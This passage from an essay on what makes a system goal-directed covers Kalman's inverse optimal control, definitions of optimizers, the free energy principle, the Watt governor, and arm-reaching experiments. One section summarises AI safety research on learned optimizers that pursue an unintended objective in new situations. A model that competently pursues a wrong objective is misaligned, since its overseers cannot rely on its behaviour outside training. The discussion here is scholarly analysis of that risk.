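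The unheated shed follows this rule with k at 0.5 per hour, so q = 1 and r = 4 satisfy the condition. If the shed starts 8 degrees colder than the air, its total penalty is 128. If it warmed twice as fast or half as fast, the total would be 160. The shed's actual rate thus minimizes the combined penalty for staying cold and warming quickly, although heat is only passing through its walls in proportion to the difference in temperature.

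Kalman also found that when a system has several variables, some stable feedback rules are not optimal for any cost of this quadratic kind. This limit comes from restricting the form of the cost. If the cost may be (u + kx)², then the policy u = −kx is optimal because it makes the cost zero. The same construction works for any rule, because the cost penalizes only departures from that rule.

Knowing that a system minimizes something still tells us something about it. A system with a strictly falling function cannot cycle forever, and the function can mark out part of a basin of attraction, as the value 19.6 did for the pendulum. But the shed and the room with an accurate thermometer move in exactly the same way, so they share every Lyapunov function and every cost function. When the thermometer reads 3 degrees too high, the room cools from 20 degrees to 17, and the squared distance from 20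 rises throughout. An observer can switch to the squared distance from 17, but only after learning what the room did. The original function did not show that a false reading would affect the room but not the shed.

### What counts as an optimizer

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, welcomed this kind of generality. In *Principles of the Self-Organizing System* (1962), he argued that any isolated system with unchanging laws moves toward equilibrium, and that whatever remains there must be able to withstand the system's disturbances and is therefore adapted to its world. One of his examples was a computer that starts with random digits, repeatedly multiplies two of them, and replaces one with the last digit of the product. Even digits displace odd ones because an even number times any whole number is even, and zeros eventually displace all the others because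 zero times anything is zero.

By this standard, a pendulum's bob is adapted to the bottom of its swing. Ashby could have accepted that, because he wanted to show that adaptation needs no special ingredient, and he thought the interesting results would come from systems large enough to have complex equilibria. But if the bob counts as adapted, the word can't distinguish it from a kidney.

The physicist Inés Samengo makes a similarly general argument using entropy, which is roughly a measure of how many states a system might be in. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) argues that goal-directed behavior takes many initial states to a few final ones, which lowers a system's entropy, and that anyone can assign a goal to a system whose entropy falls. The laws of physics are reversible, so the information about where the system started must end up outside it. In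 one example, a demon guards a door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules through in one direction only. If the observer leaves the demon out of the system, the gas seems to have the goal of shrinking. If the observer includes the demon, whose memory records where each molecule came from, the entropy stays constant. Information about the pendulum's starting position likewise passes into the motion of the surrounding air, so its many starting states lead to one final state only if the observer leaves out the air.

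Samengo concludes that observers create agents by drawing boundaries. Some attributions of goals are still better than others, because attributing a goal is justified only if it improves predictions. If the demon sometimes stops working, a model in which the gas wants to shrink becomes less accurate. The forces that bring a pendulum to rest don't stop, so "it wants to hang straight down" predicts its behavior very well. Samengo adds that observers don't attribute purpose when the source of order is evident, but that is a fact about the observers rather than the system.

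AI safety researchers need a stricter definition, because they want to find out whether a trained system is itself pursuing an objective. Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* criticizes definitions on which a system optimizes a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or behaved randomly. A bottle cap keeps far more water in the bottle than would stay there without it, but it is only a rigid object. Filan's liver likewise greatly increases his bank balance, since he could not earn money without it, but nobody would say that it is optimizing his income.

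The definition also fails in the opposite direction, as Filan later noticed in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. He borrows from thought experiments in which a person chooses to do something but could not have done otherwise. A simple case is a house with a spare thermostat that takes over whenever the main one fails. Removing the main thermostat would not change the temperature, even though it regulates the temperature until it is removed.

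Filan thinks a better definition should refer to the algorithm inside a system, so that someone could recognize an optimizer without running it. In a later review, he wrote that he knew of no one who had developed such a definition. A reader of the original post proposed that an optimizer must sense the state of something, have at least two possible actions, and connect the two in a way that tends to raise some objective. This proposal is close to a definition of control. It excludes the lid, which senses nothing, and it excludes the liver as an optimizer of bank balances, because the liver senses blood and not bank balances. The reader was unsure about bubbles in boiling water, which move toward lower pressure. The false-input test excludes them, because a bubble has no reading of the pressure that someone could falsify without changing the pressure itself.

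Alex Flint keeps to the outside view and tries to repair it. In *The ground of optimization*, he defines an optimizing system as one that moves from a broad basin of attraction toward a small set of target configurations, and continues to do so despite disturbances. The lid fails, since it only keeps the water where it already is, and spilled water does not return. Billiard balls fail because a nudge changes where they come to rest. A satellite fails because after a nudge it stays in its new orbit. (Flint later lists the satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop that attracts nearby paths, which contradicts this.)

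Flint accepts that a ball in a valley meets his definition, but he regards it as a weak case on a continuous scale. If a robot is also trying to get the ball to the bottom, the system is more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would stop it from rolling. This is a reasonable answer to the equilibrium problem, since a continuous scale doesn't need to exclude the ball. Another dimension of Flint's scale, retargetability, is closer to what Nagel wanted to capture. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change could give it a new target. Changing a few memory cells would make the robot take the ball elsewhere, but no such change would redirect a ball that is simply rolling. Yet a steel ball on a table with two electromagnets is also retargetable if a tiny switch controls which magnet is on, even though nothing on the table senses where the ball is.

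*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer by what happens inside it, as Filan recommends. Under this definition, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. This excludes the pendulum and the lid. It also excludes an ordinary thermostat, which has a reference value but doesn't consider alternatives.

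Hubinger and colleagues contrast an optimizer's own objective with its "behavioral objective", the one its behavior appears to optimize. Arguably even a brick has a behavioral objective, which awards 1 for doing what the brick does and 0 for anything else. This is as empty as the cost (u + kx)². The distinction between an optimizer's own objective and its behavioral objective matters when two non-empty objectives fit the same behavior. Suppose a program learns to reach the doors in a set of mazes, and all of the doors happen to be red. Heading for doors and heading for red things then earn the same score, so the training record can't show which the program learned. Testing it in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors would show which.

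The demand for an explicitly represented objective is harder to apply than it looks. One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with an estimate x and repeatedly moves it down the slope of (x² − 2)², and it still converges if someone overwrites the estimate while it is running. (Flint says that it can start from any number, but starting at −1 leads to −√2, and starting at 0 stops it immediately.) The program also calculates (x² − 2)² at each step, but only the slope affects the estimate, so deleting the line that contains the objective would not change the answer. If the formula for the slope also counts as representing the objective, it is unclear why the rewired room's heater and cooler do not represent 20 degrees.

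Hubinger and colleagues raise a different doubt in a footnote. They assume a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. Their best defense is practical, since they worry about systems that competently pursue the wrong objective in new situations, and internal search is one plausible way this could happen.

### Whether anyone can measure a goal

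In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from a system's behavior or from its internal workings. The main behavioral measure they criticize is by Matt MacDermott and colleagues. It counts a decision as directed toward a goal to the extent that one can predict the decision by assuming it is optimal for that goal. A mouse that always takes the best route to the cheese scores high, and one that wanders at random scores low.

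When Rajcic and Søgaard remove the cheese, every route is equally good, so searching for cheese looks the same as wandering. Then they replace the cheese with a black hole, which the mouse reaches whichever way it turns. MacDermott and colleagues had proved that a system cannot be goal-directed toward something it cannot affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard think that whether this rules out the black hole as a goal depends on how one sets up the model. They also ask whether the mouse's goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese today, or an end to hunger. Adding another mouse that competes for the cheese makes the calculation harder, since each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and it grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

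To test the inside approach, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to identify a network's task from its raw weights. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. The experiment is weak support for such a broad claim. A network that sorts points into two classes hardly has a goal, and the failure of two kinds of probe does not show that the information is missing, as they partly concede. Running each network on new examples from both tasks would probably have revealed which one it had learned.

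Kalman's inverse problem gives them better support than their own experiment does. The shed's behavior determines only the ratio of q to r, and allowing a wider range of cost functions leaves even more undetermined. If measuring goals requires finding the one objective that a system really has, behavior alone isn't enough.

*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on AI agents and human override, answers that such a measure makes the interpretation explicit, because it scores behavior relative to a stated set of candidate objectives. Speed is also relative to something, but it is still a matter of fact. The paper grants, however, that a high score shows only that some objective fits the behavior, not that the objective is the agent's own.

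Experiments can narrow the candidates further than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest. To show that a goal need not lie entirely inside the animal, they imagine a mouse that finds cheese by searching for something yellow. If researchers put a yellow sponge in the maze, the mouse's choice is evidence about whether it responds to the color. Such trials could never distinguish every possible goal from every other, such as finding cheese from finding cheese within the next hour. Still, where the mouse goes does not depend on how anyone models it. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful tools if researchers state their assumptions, and they recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations.

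### The free energy principle

The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed as a general account of brains and living things, is an ambitious attempt to describe stable systems as minimizers. The pendulum illustrates its starting point. Suppose that air molecules jostle the bob at random, so that it never quite comes to rest. Over a long time it will be in some states more often than others. Let p be the long-run probability of a state, and call −log p its surprise. For the pendulum, the surprise is the energy E divided by a number that measures the strength of the jostling, plus a constant. Friction moves the bob toward less surprising states, while the exchange of height for speed moves it among equally surprising ones. The principle assumes that the motion of noisy systems in general splits in a similar way, so that a system tends toward the states it is usually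 found in.

Friston's further step brings in inference. The theory divides the world into internal states, external states, and a boundary of sensory and active states between them, as with the inside of a cell, its surroundings and its membrane. The boundary is a Markov blanket if, for anyone who knows its state, the internal states carry no further information about the external ones. Free energy is then

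F = −log p(b) + D

where b is the state of the blanket. D, which is never negative, is the mismatch between the beliefs that the internal states encode about the outside and the probabilities that someone could correctly work out from b. A system that lowers F by lowering D is improving its beliefs. The principle holds that any system that keeps up a steady state behind a Markov blanket behaves as if its internal states were inferring what is outside.

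In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) examined Friston's 2013 argument step by step. They found two definitions of the blanket in the literature. In one, internal and external states do not act on each other directly; in the other, they are statistically independent given the blanket. Neither condition implies the other, as can be seen in systems with just four variables. Biehl and colleagues also give counterexamples to the central lemma, which asserts that the required free energy exists. Even where it does exist, the encoded beliefs can be arbitrarily far from the correct probabilities. Friston had reasoned that D must be at its minimum because its slope is zero, but in this argument the slope is zero everywhere, so D could be constant at any value.

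Newer versions of the theory attach the beliefs to the most likely internal state given the blanket, rather than to the actual internal state. Biehl and colleagues treat this as a different proposal, outside the scope of their critique. But they note that the most likely internal state depends only on the blanket, so it is unclear whether the inside of the system encodes the beliefs.

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, tested the newer theory on the simplest systems that could satisfy it, which are linear, noisy and weakly coupled. The required conditions held only for a very narrow range of parameters, and only in systems without the asymmetries between perception and action that one expects in a living thing.

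Aguilera and colleagues also found that the argument confuses an average of changes with the change of an average. When a thermometer reads 20 degrees, the room is sometimes warming and sometimes cooling, so the average change may be zero. But what the room does next on a particular evening depends on what has just happened to it, which the average leaves out. They compare the principle with the statement that a population of organisms maximizes fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what any one organism will do.

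Defenders replied in several commentaries. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept that the theory was ambiguous about how a system's most likely state moves, but argue that the critics misinterpreted surprise and free energy, especially their slopes and minima. Other defenders already held that the appearance of inference emerges only on average. This claim is easier to defend but less informative about any particular system, since a system can look on average as if it were making inferences without having a sensor that anyone could fool. This dispute doesn't affect models that assume from the start that an agent minimizes free energy, as Biehl and colleagues point out, and scientists can test those models of brains and behavior separately.

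### Looking ahead

Beni and Friston apply the free energy principle to a cup of tea cooling in a cold room and accept that the tea is goal-directed in a basic sense, so they do not claim that the principle picks out agents. They rank systems by how far ahead their models reach, and the tea ranks lowest because its cooling depends only on the present difference in temperature and requires no model of the future. A person who adds milk to the tea has a model of what the milk will do and can choose between actions by their expected results, so on this view people can have goals but the weather cannot. Beni and Friston describe such a person as minimizing expected free energy, which is the expected cost of an action (such as a scalded tongue) minus the information the person expects to gain from it (such as by taking a careful sip).

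This criterion separates the pendulum from a planner, but it groups the thermostat with the pendulum. The cooling tea follows the same passive equation as the shed, while a room with an ordinary thermostat acts on a sensed reading. Neither the tea nor the room anticipates anything, so a scale of foresight would give both the lowest grade. Foresight and control are separate properties. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a theory of agency, reserves agency in the strong sense for systems that anticipate. On this account, a system can compensate for disturbances and return to a state that keeps it alive without anticipating anything.

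Kalman's result also lets an observer describe the shed as if it had weighed all its future costs, so optimal behavior is not evidence of planning. A better test would change what the tea drinker expects without changing the tea. For example, an experimenter could tell her that the milk in the jug is boiling hot. If she adds milk because of what she expects it to do, she will put the jug down before pouring, whereas someone who pours from habit will go ahead.

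## The Watt governor: feedback without a separate comparator

The Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine, responds only to the engine's current speed. Like a cooling cup of tea, it has no foresight, but it responds through a moving part whose position depends on the engine's speed. Philosophers still disagree about whether this part measures anything.

A steam engine's speed depends on its steam supply and its load. If one engine drives a row of looms and someone connects another loom, every loom slows down unless more steam reaches the engine. A worker at the valve might react too slowly. The Scottish engineer James Watt solved the problem with a mechanism that windmills already used.

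The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle at a speed proportional to its own. Two arms hang from hinges on the spindle, each with a metal ball at its end. When the spindle turns faster, the balls swing outward and upward. The rising arms move a sleeve along the spindle, and a linkage from the sleeve partly closes the throttle valve in the steam pipe. Less steam reaches the engine, so it slows. As it slows, the balls sink and the valve opens.

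At any steady speed above a certain minimum, the arms come to rest where the outward effect of the rotation balances the inward effect of gravity, which happens when

cos θ = g/(lω²)

where θ is the angle between the arm and the spindle, l is the length of the arm, g is the strength of gravity, and ω is the speed of the spindle in radians per second. The balls then hang g/ω² below the hinge. At 60 turns per minute that is about 25 centimeters, and at 66 turns it is about 21. Each speed has its own height, and each height has its own valve opening.

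No part of Watt's governor stores the desired speed. To illustrate this, the philosopher Tim van Gelder imagined how a programmer would design a governor. The program would measure the flywheel's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If they differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate the change in pressure needed, work out the new valve setting, adjust the valve and start again. Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, lists the parts such a machine would need, including a device to calculate the difference in speed, which Watt's governor lacks.

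The arms can balance the effect of rotation against the pull of gravity at many speeds, settling at a different angle for each. This balance could be called a comparison, but it does not make any one speed the right one.

### Moderators and governors

In *On Governors* (1868), the physicist James Clerk Maxwell divided speed regulators into two classes. A moderator only reduces the change in speed that follows a change in load or steam, whereas a governor in the strict sense removes it. Maxwell classed Watt's device as a moderator, and credited the engineer C. W. Siemens with observing that such devices do not deserve to be called governors.

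A moderator changes the power in proportion to the gap between the actual speed v and a normal speed V. If F is the change in power for each unit of speed, the engine settles at

v = V + (P − R)/F

where P is the driving power before the moderator's correction and R is the resistance of the load. Suppose that an engine runs at 100 revolutions per minute (rpm) with P equal to R, and that the throttle changes the power by 5 units per rpm. Connecting more looms raises the load by 20 units, so the engine settles at 100 − 20/5, or 96 rpm. It stays 4 rpm slower for as long as the extra looms are running. The arms let in the additional 20 units only because they hang lower, and they hang lower only because the engine is slower. If the engine returned to 100 rpm, the valve would return to its old opening and the engine would slow down again.

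A throttle that changed the power by 20 units per rpm would reduce the loss to 1 rpm. But Maxwell warned that there is generally a limit to how strongly the throttle can respond, beyond which a disturbance becomes a growing oscillation instead of dying away. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin reached this limit with his own governor, which began to oscillate while the machine's main shaft jerked.

In a governor proper, the error in speed drives a separate moving piece, which keeps adding resistance while the machine is too fast and keeps removing it while the machine is too slow. In Jenkin's design, a spinning piece rubs against the edge of a loose wheel that works a brake. Friction turns the wheel one way, more strongly at higher speeds, and a hanging weight turns it the other way. The two cancel at only one speed. At any other speed the wheel keeps turning and adjusting the brake, so its position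 acts as a running total of the error, like the one a car's cruise control keeps.

Jenkin's governor does have an identifiable comparator. Friction on its wheel measures the speed, a weight sets the reference value, and the wheel moves according to the difference. A heavier weight gives a higher speed. Weinberger writes that engineers did not achieve control that holds a quantity constant until the 1920s, but in 1868 Maxwell had already described Jenkin's governor, which was used in electrical experiments.

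Changing the balls and arms of Watt's governor so that they balance at only one speed makes it isochronous. According to CodeCogs' *engine governors*, an isochronous governor always flies to one extreme position or the other. Maxwell describes designs by William Thomson and Léon Foucault that use this tendency. When the speed departs from normal, the balls move steadily outward or inward, but a brake that strengthens as they move out corrects the speed before they travel far.

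### What the governor keeps steady

Accounts of Watt's governor usually describe it as keeping the engine's speed constant. Weinberger objects that in the standard equations, the steady speed varies inversely with the square root of a quantity that grows with the load. Weinberger calls this dependence weak, but the square root alone does not make it so, since doubling the quantity would cut the speed by 29 percent. The speed varies little only if a slight movement of the arms greatly changes the steam supply, which corresponds to a large F in Maxwell's equation.

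The equations also contain a "desired speed," which looks like a reference value. Weinberger argues that it is only a placeholder, and a simple formula for this kind of regulator shows why:

steam = k(r − v) + b

where r is the desired speed and b is a fixed extra amount. With k at 5, r at 100 and b at 50, the formula reduces to 550 − 5v. With r at 110 and b at 0, it also reduces to 550 − 5v. The mechanism determines the 550 but not how to divide it between r and b, so nothing in it settles whether the desired speed is 100 or 110. Jenkin's governor leaves no such choice, because its wheel comes to rest at only one speed.

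Negative feedback does not set the governor apart either. Even with no valve or engine attached, if a motor turns the spindle at a constant speed and someone lifts the arms, the arms sink back to their former angle, much as a marble settles in a bowl.

Weinberger proposes that the governor also has the function of matching the steam supply to the load. An engine runs at a steady speed only when the turning force from the steam equals the resistance of the load. In the loom example, the load and the steam's contribution both rise by exactly 20 units while the speed changes by 4 rpm, so the matching is exact but the speed is only approximately constant.

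Over short times, the engine's speed moves the governor's arms, and the arms change the steam supply. According to Weinberger, this order reverses once the engine has settled. The load determines how much steam the engine needs, and this determines the angle of the arms and the speed. Holding the speed fixed would therefore stop the governor from working, because the arms could not move to let in more steam. Weinberger compares this with bodily regulation, in which blood pressure and temperature vary over the day as the body's needs change.

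Engineers already knew about this function. The textbook *Theory of Machines and Mechanisms* defines governors by the balance they maintain between a system's energy supply and its load. Weinberger accepts that the idea is familiar but argues that the usual mathematics makes it hard to see.

The governor does function to match supply to load, but this does not show that it controls anything. Any machine that runs steadily has the same balance, whether or not a reading of its speed helped to produce it. A bathtub's outflow also comes to match its inflow exactly, without any sensor. Matching does not require the speed to vary either, since a machine with Jenkin's governor balances power against load at a constant speed.

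### Whether the arms stand for speed

Van Gelder (1995) offered Watt's governor as a model of how minds could work without computation or representations, which are inner states that stand in for something else. He contrasted it with an imagined program that measures, calculates and acts in turn, passing results from one part to another. In Watt's device, the engine, arms and valve all move at the same time, and no part sends a result to the next.

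In 1998 the philosopher William Bechtel replied in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* that the angle of the arms does stand in for the engine's speed. His criterion is whether some part of the system uses one state as a substitute for another. The speed of a flywheel cannot open or close a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn the speed into an angle, which the linkage can turn into a valve opening.

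Van Gelder pointed out that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel thinks this shows little, because they do describe the arms rising with the speed and the valve responding to the arms. Van Gelder also denied that the arms' angle reliably corresponds to the speed. The arms take time to move, so their angle is out of date whenever the speed is changing. Wheeler, who largely sides with van Gelder, stresses that the governor matters most at these moments. Bechtel answers that the late angle can still represent the speed, because it is only partly inaccurate and representations can be inaccurate.

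Van Gelder considered this his deepest argument: the angle and the speed continuously determine each other, and he thought this relationship too complex for the idea of representation to capture. Bechtel sees no conflict, because a state can stand in for the speed and also help to change it. For example, the reading of a thermometer in a heated room depends on the temperature and also affects it through the heating.

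Bechtel's replies are convincing, but they show only that the governor measures the engine's speed. None of the three components in his analysis, the flywheel, the arms and the valve, calculates a difference from a desired speed, so van Gelder can still be right that the device makes no comparison.

### Turning the shaft from outside

Nagel used the governor to explain how a goal-directed system differs from a pendulum. In a passage that Bedau quotes, he says that when the governor is not connected to the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms, because no law of nature links the two. They are linked only because someone has connected the governor to the engine.

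Bedau's shattered bowl was meant to show that the same is true of a marble, but breaking the bowl and disconnecting the governor have different effects. Shattering the bowl removes the slope that pushed the marble back. Disconnecting the spindle from the flywheel removes only the source of the reading, while the arms, sleeve and valve go on responding to whatever turns the spindle. Unlike with the bowl, an experimenter can put in a false speed at the break.

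The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Centrifugal Governor*, a physics museum exhibit, lets visitors carry out half of this experiment. A visitor turns a handle in place of the engine and then suddenly turns it faster. The balls move outward and the throttle valve partly closes, although there is no engine to slow down.

The other half needs a running engine. Suppose the engine is turning at its usual 100 rpm when the experimenter disconnects the spindle and drives it with a small motor as if the engine were turning at 110. At 5 units per rpm, the valve cuts power by 50 units, and the engine slows even though its speed was right. It keeps slowing because the false reading stays the same however slow the engine gets. As with the warmed thermometer, the tampering is too small a disturbance to explain the result by itself.

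A milder version leaves the spindle connected but changes the gearing, so that the spindle turns 10 percent too fast at any engine speed. With the load unchanged, the engine needs the same steam as before, so the arms must return to their old angle and the spindle to its old speed. The engine then settles at 100/1.1, or about 91 rpm, just as the room with the faulty thermometer settled at the wrong temperature. Jenkin's governor can err in the same way, because its speed depends partly on the friction between two surfaces whose condition, Maxwell noted, changes. If oil got onto the wheel, the friction at each speed would fall and the machine would settle at a higher speed.

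By this test, Watt's governor controls the engine's speed, though imperfectly, because its action depends on a reading that someone can falsify. It has no distinct comparator. Van Gelder's imagined program, which has a part that subtracts, would also settle at about 91 rpm if its speedometer read 10 percent too high.

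## The arm as a spring: reaching a target without feeling the arm

A Watt governor with a disconnected spindle cannot regulate an engine, because it no longer responds to the engine's speed. An arm seems to depend less on feedback. In the late 1970s, Andres Polit and Emilio Bizzi cut the sensory nerves from monkeys' arms. The monkeys could still move the arm to a target, even after a motor had moved it to a new starting position that they could neither see nor feel.

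The best-known explanation is the equilibrium-point hypothesis, which the physiologist Anatol Feldman proposed in the mid-1960s. Muscles can pull but not push, so a joint has muscles on opposite sides. Each behaves roughly like a spring, pulling harder as it lengthens, and the joint rests at the angle where the opposing pulls cancel. According to the hypothesis, the brain moves an arm by changing that angle, and the arm settles at the new balance point. The brain would not need to know where the arm started or to calculate the forces that carry it to the target.

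### Where two springs balance

Let θ be the angle of an elbow, with 0 degrees for a straight arm and 150 for a fully bent one. Suppose that the flexor muscles act like a spring of stiffness f that pulls toward 150, and the extensors like a spring of stiffness e that pulls toward 0. The net turning force is

f(150 − θ) − eθ = −(f + e)(θ − θ₀), where θ₀ = 150f/(f + e)

The same kind of pull brings the ball to the bottom of the bowl. If the two stiffnesses are equal, the elbow settles at 75 degrees. If the flexors are twice as stiff as the extensors, it settles at 100 degrees. Doubling both stiffnesses does not move the balance point but makes the arm harder to push away from it, so the brain could set the arm's position and stiffness separately. θ₀ does not depend on the starting angle, so the arm should end in the same place wherever it begins.

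This version of the hypothesis, the α-model, came out of the work on monkeys. In this model, the brain's commands set how strongly each muscle contracts, and therefore how stiff it is. Nothing has to sense the arm on its way to the target, so the arm converges passively.

### Monkeys that could not feel the arm

Polit and Bizzi (1978, 1979) trained monkeys to point at lights with the forearm, which lay in a splint that turned at the elbow. They could not see the arm. On some trials a motor moved the forearm to a different angle after a light came on but before the muscles began to act. The monkeys still reached the target.

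Normal monkeys could have done this by sensing the displacement and correcting for it. Polit and Bizzi therefore cut the dorsal roots, which carry sensation from the arm into the spinal cord, and repeated the test. The monkeys still reached the target from the displaced position. A program that pushed the arm a set distance would have missed by about the size of the displacement.

Bizzi and colleagues (1984) then asked whether the balance point jumps to the target at once or moves there gradually. In one experiment they held the forearm at its starting position while the monkey tried to move it, and then let go. The longer they held the arm, the faster it accelerated on release, and the pull took at least 400 milliseconds to reach its full strength. If the balance point had jumped, the pull would have been equally strong however long they held the arm.

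Slowly building muscle force could explain that result without any movement of the balance point. A second experiment tested this possibility in a monkey that had no feeling in its arm. Early in the movement, a motor carried the forearm straight to the target and released it. A weak pull toward the target would have left the arm there. Instead, the arm moved back toward its starting position before going to the target. The balance point was evidently still moving toward the target, so the muscles pulled the arm back toward it.

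These animals may still have had some information about the arm. In 1994 Lackner and Dizio pointed out that some signals may travel through the ventral roots, which the surgery leaves intact, and that a push on the arm also presses the animal's body against its seat. It is hard to see how such faint cues could guide an arm accurately, but they make the experiments less conclusive than they appear.

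Evidence from people is also mixed. Miall, Haggard and Cole (2017), in *Control of wrist movement in deafferented man*, tested a man whose nerve disease had left him unable to feel the angle of his wrist. He could make larger or smaller movements on request without looking. To reach a given angle from an unknown start, he seemed to move to a central position first and go on from there. He would not have needed this detour if he could set a balance point for every angle. But the detour would help only if he could reach the central position from any start, so he may have set a balance point for that position and then moved a chosen distance from it.

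### The version with a reflex

Feldman's own version, the λ-model, gives sensing a role. Muscles contain sense organs called spindles, which signal the muscle's length to the spinal cord. When a muscle lengthens beyond some threshold, the nerve cells that drive it respond by making it contract. This is the stretch reflex, familiar from the knee jerk. In the λ-model the brain sets the threshold length, λ, and leaves the contraction to the reflex. Mangalam and Stergiou (2026), in *The equilibrium point hypothesis revisited*, give a simplified form of the rule:

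F = k(l − λ)⁺ − bl′

Here F is the muscle's force, l is its length, and l′ is the rate at which the length changes. The constants k and b are stiffness and damping. The raised plus sign means that the first term is zero when l is below λ. A muscle 1 centimeter past its threshold pulls with force k, and one 2 centimeters past it pulls twice as hard. Two opposing muscles of this kind again have a balance point, which the brain moves by shifting their thresholds.

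The rule looks like a spring's, but the reflex depends on the length l only through the spindles' reading, s. The reflex part of the force is k(s − λ), which is the thermostat's rule with the sign reversed, because a muscle acts by shortening. λ is a reference value, and the reflex controls the arm in the sense that a thermostat controls a room's temperature. Parr, Ramstead and Friston make the comparison explicit in *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*, where they treat these reflexes as closed feedback loops that correct departures from the sensations the brain predicts. It is less clear whether the loop has a distinct comparator, because the nerve cell that in effect subtracts λ from the reading also drives the muscle.

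The false-input test therefore separates the two versions, because falsifying the arm's sensations during the approach should move the end point in the λ-model but not in the α-model. Vibrating a tendon makes the spindles respond as if the muscle were longer than it is. In 1981 Charles Capaday and J. D. Cooke vibrated tendons in people who were moving the forearm to a learned position without seeing it. When they vibrated the muscle that the movement was stretching, the arm stopped short. The λ-model predicts this, because a muscle that seems too long will pull harder against the movement. But the brain might instead have used the false length to end the movement early, so the result shows that people with intact sensation use the length reading, but not where in the nervous system they use it.

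### Why a vanishing force should not matter

Both versions make a prediction that does not depend on tampering with the senses. Suppose an arm of mass m moves toward a balance point x₀ with stiffness k and damping b, and that some device adds a force proportional to the arm's speed:

mx″ = −k(x − x₀) − bx′ + Bx′

The constant B sets how strongly the device helps or hinders. As long as the arm's swings die out, it comes to rest, where x′ and x″ are both zero. The equation then reduces to 0 = −k(x − x₀), so x = x₀. The outside force can change the arm's path or how long the movement takes, but it is zero once the arm stops, so the spring alone determines the final position. A constant push would shift the resting point, as the sunshine did for the shed.

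The same holds if a controller with an accurate sensor produces the pull toward x₀, because its equation has the same form. A lasting miss would therefore be evidence against any steady pull toward a fixed end point, whether or not sensing produces it.

### Reaching in a rotating room

Lackner and Dizio tested the prediction in *Rapid Adaptation to Coriolis Force Perturbations of Arm Trajectory* (1994). Their subjects sat in the dark at the center of a closed room that turned counterclockwise ten times a minute. After the room reached full speed, they waited a minute or more for the balance organs of the inner ear to settle. Each subject then reached forward to a light 35 centimeters away, which went out as the finger left its starting point. In a turning room, a Coriolis force pushes a forward-moving hand sideways in proportion to its speed, without anything touching the arm. The force peaked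 at about 18 percent of the hand's weight in a slow reach and about 30 percent in a fast one. It was zero before the hand moved and after it stopped.

On their first reaches during the rotation, 11 people who reached slowly and touched the surface at the end landed on average 41 millimeters to the right of where they had landed before it, in the direction of the force. Thirteen who reached quickly missed by 51 millimeters. Friction with the surface might have held the finger in the wrong place, so another 14 people pointed just above the target without touching anything. They still missed by 16 millimeters when slow and 46 when fast. The slow reaches without contact came closest to what a spring would do, since the hand had been 42 millimeters off its path and recovered more than half of that.

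The people who touched the surface improved within a few reaches, and by the 40th they were almost as accurate as before. When the room stopped, their next reaches were off by nearly 40 millimeters in the opposite direction, as if they were compensating for a force that was no longer there. The people who did not touch the surface learned to reach in a straight line, but to the wrong place.

The aftereffect suggests that the brain had learned what forces to expect and built them into its commands. Researchers call this learned knowledge an internal model. Like the timer on the lawn sprinkler, a command prepared in advance takes no account of what happens while it runs.

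In *Recent tests of the equilibrium-point hypothesis (lambda model)* (1998), Feldman, Ostry and colleagues defended the hypothesis. Equifinality holds only if the brain's commands stay the same, and they argued that the commands had changed in the rotating room. They also suggested that the forces might have been too small to set off a corrective response. Dizio and Lackner answered the first point in 2001 by testing five people whose inner ears did not work and who could not sense the rotation in the dark. On their first reaches, these people made the same kind of error as five people with normal inner ears. So a reaction to feeling the room turn did not cause the errors, although the commands could have changed for some other reason.

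### A wrist that stops short

*Adaptive Control of Goal-Oriented Human Arm Movement* (Hinder, 2003) describes an experiment that Hinder and Theodore Milner designed to meet both objections. Subjects bent the wrist by 30 degrees without seeing it, while a motor helped in proportion to the wrist's speed. They practiced this 500 to 700 times before the day of the experiment. During the experiment, on a randomly chosen tenth of the trials, the motor gave its full help or 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent less, without warning. This changes only B in the equation above, so the wrist should have ended at 30 degrees every time.

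The arm stopped short of the target, and the average shortfall grew in proportion to the missing help, from about 1.5 degrees to about 6. This is expected if the brain uses an internal model, because it would send the flexors too weak a command and activate the extensors to brake against help that never comes. Friction in the apparatus could explain at most half a degree of the shortfall.

Hinder and Milner also recorded the electrical activity of four wrist muscles. Until the wrist would normally have begun to swing back and forth around the target, the activity was the same whether or not the motor helped. This matters for the λ-model because, in that model, a lagging wrist leaves the flexors longer than they should be, so the reflex should have made them work harder.

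The evidence has some gaps. Hinder could not measure the reflex thresholds during the altered trials, so he compared thresholds in the trials before and after them, and found no reliable change. The subjects were also told not to correct their movements. A sixth person could not help doing so, and made late movements toward the target on 24 of the 50 test trials, so Hinder left that person's data out. This shows that someone could notice the miss and act on it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the first movement than about where an arm would end up if its owner were free to adjust it.

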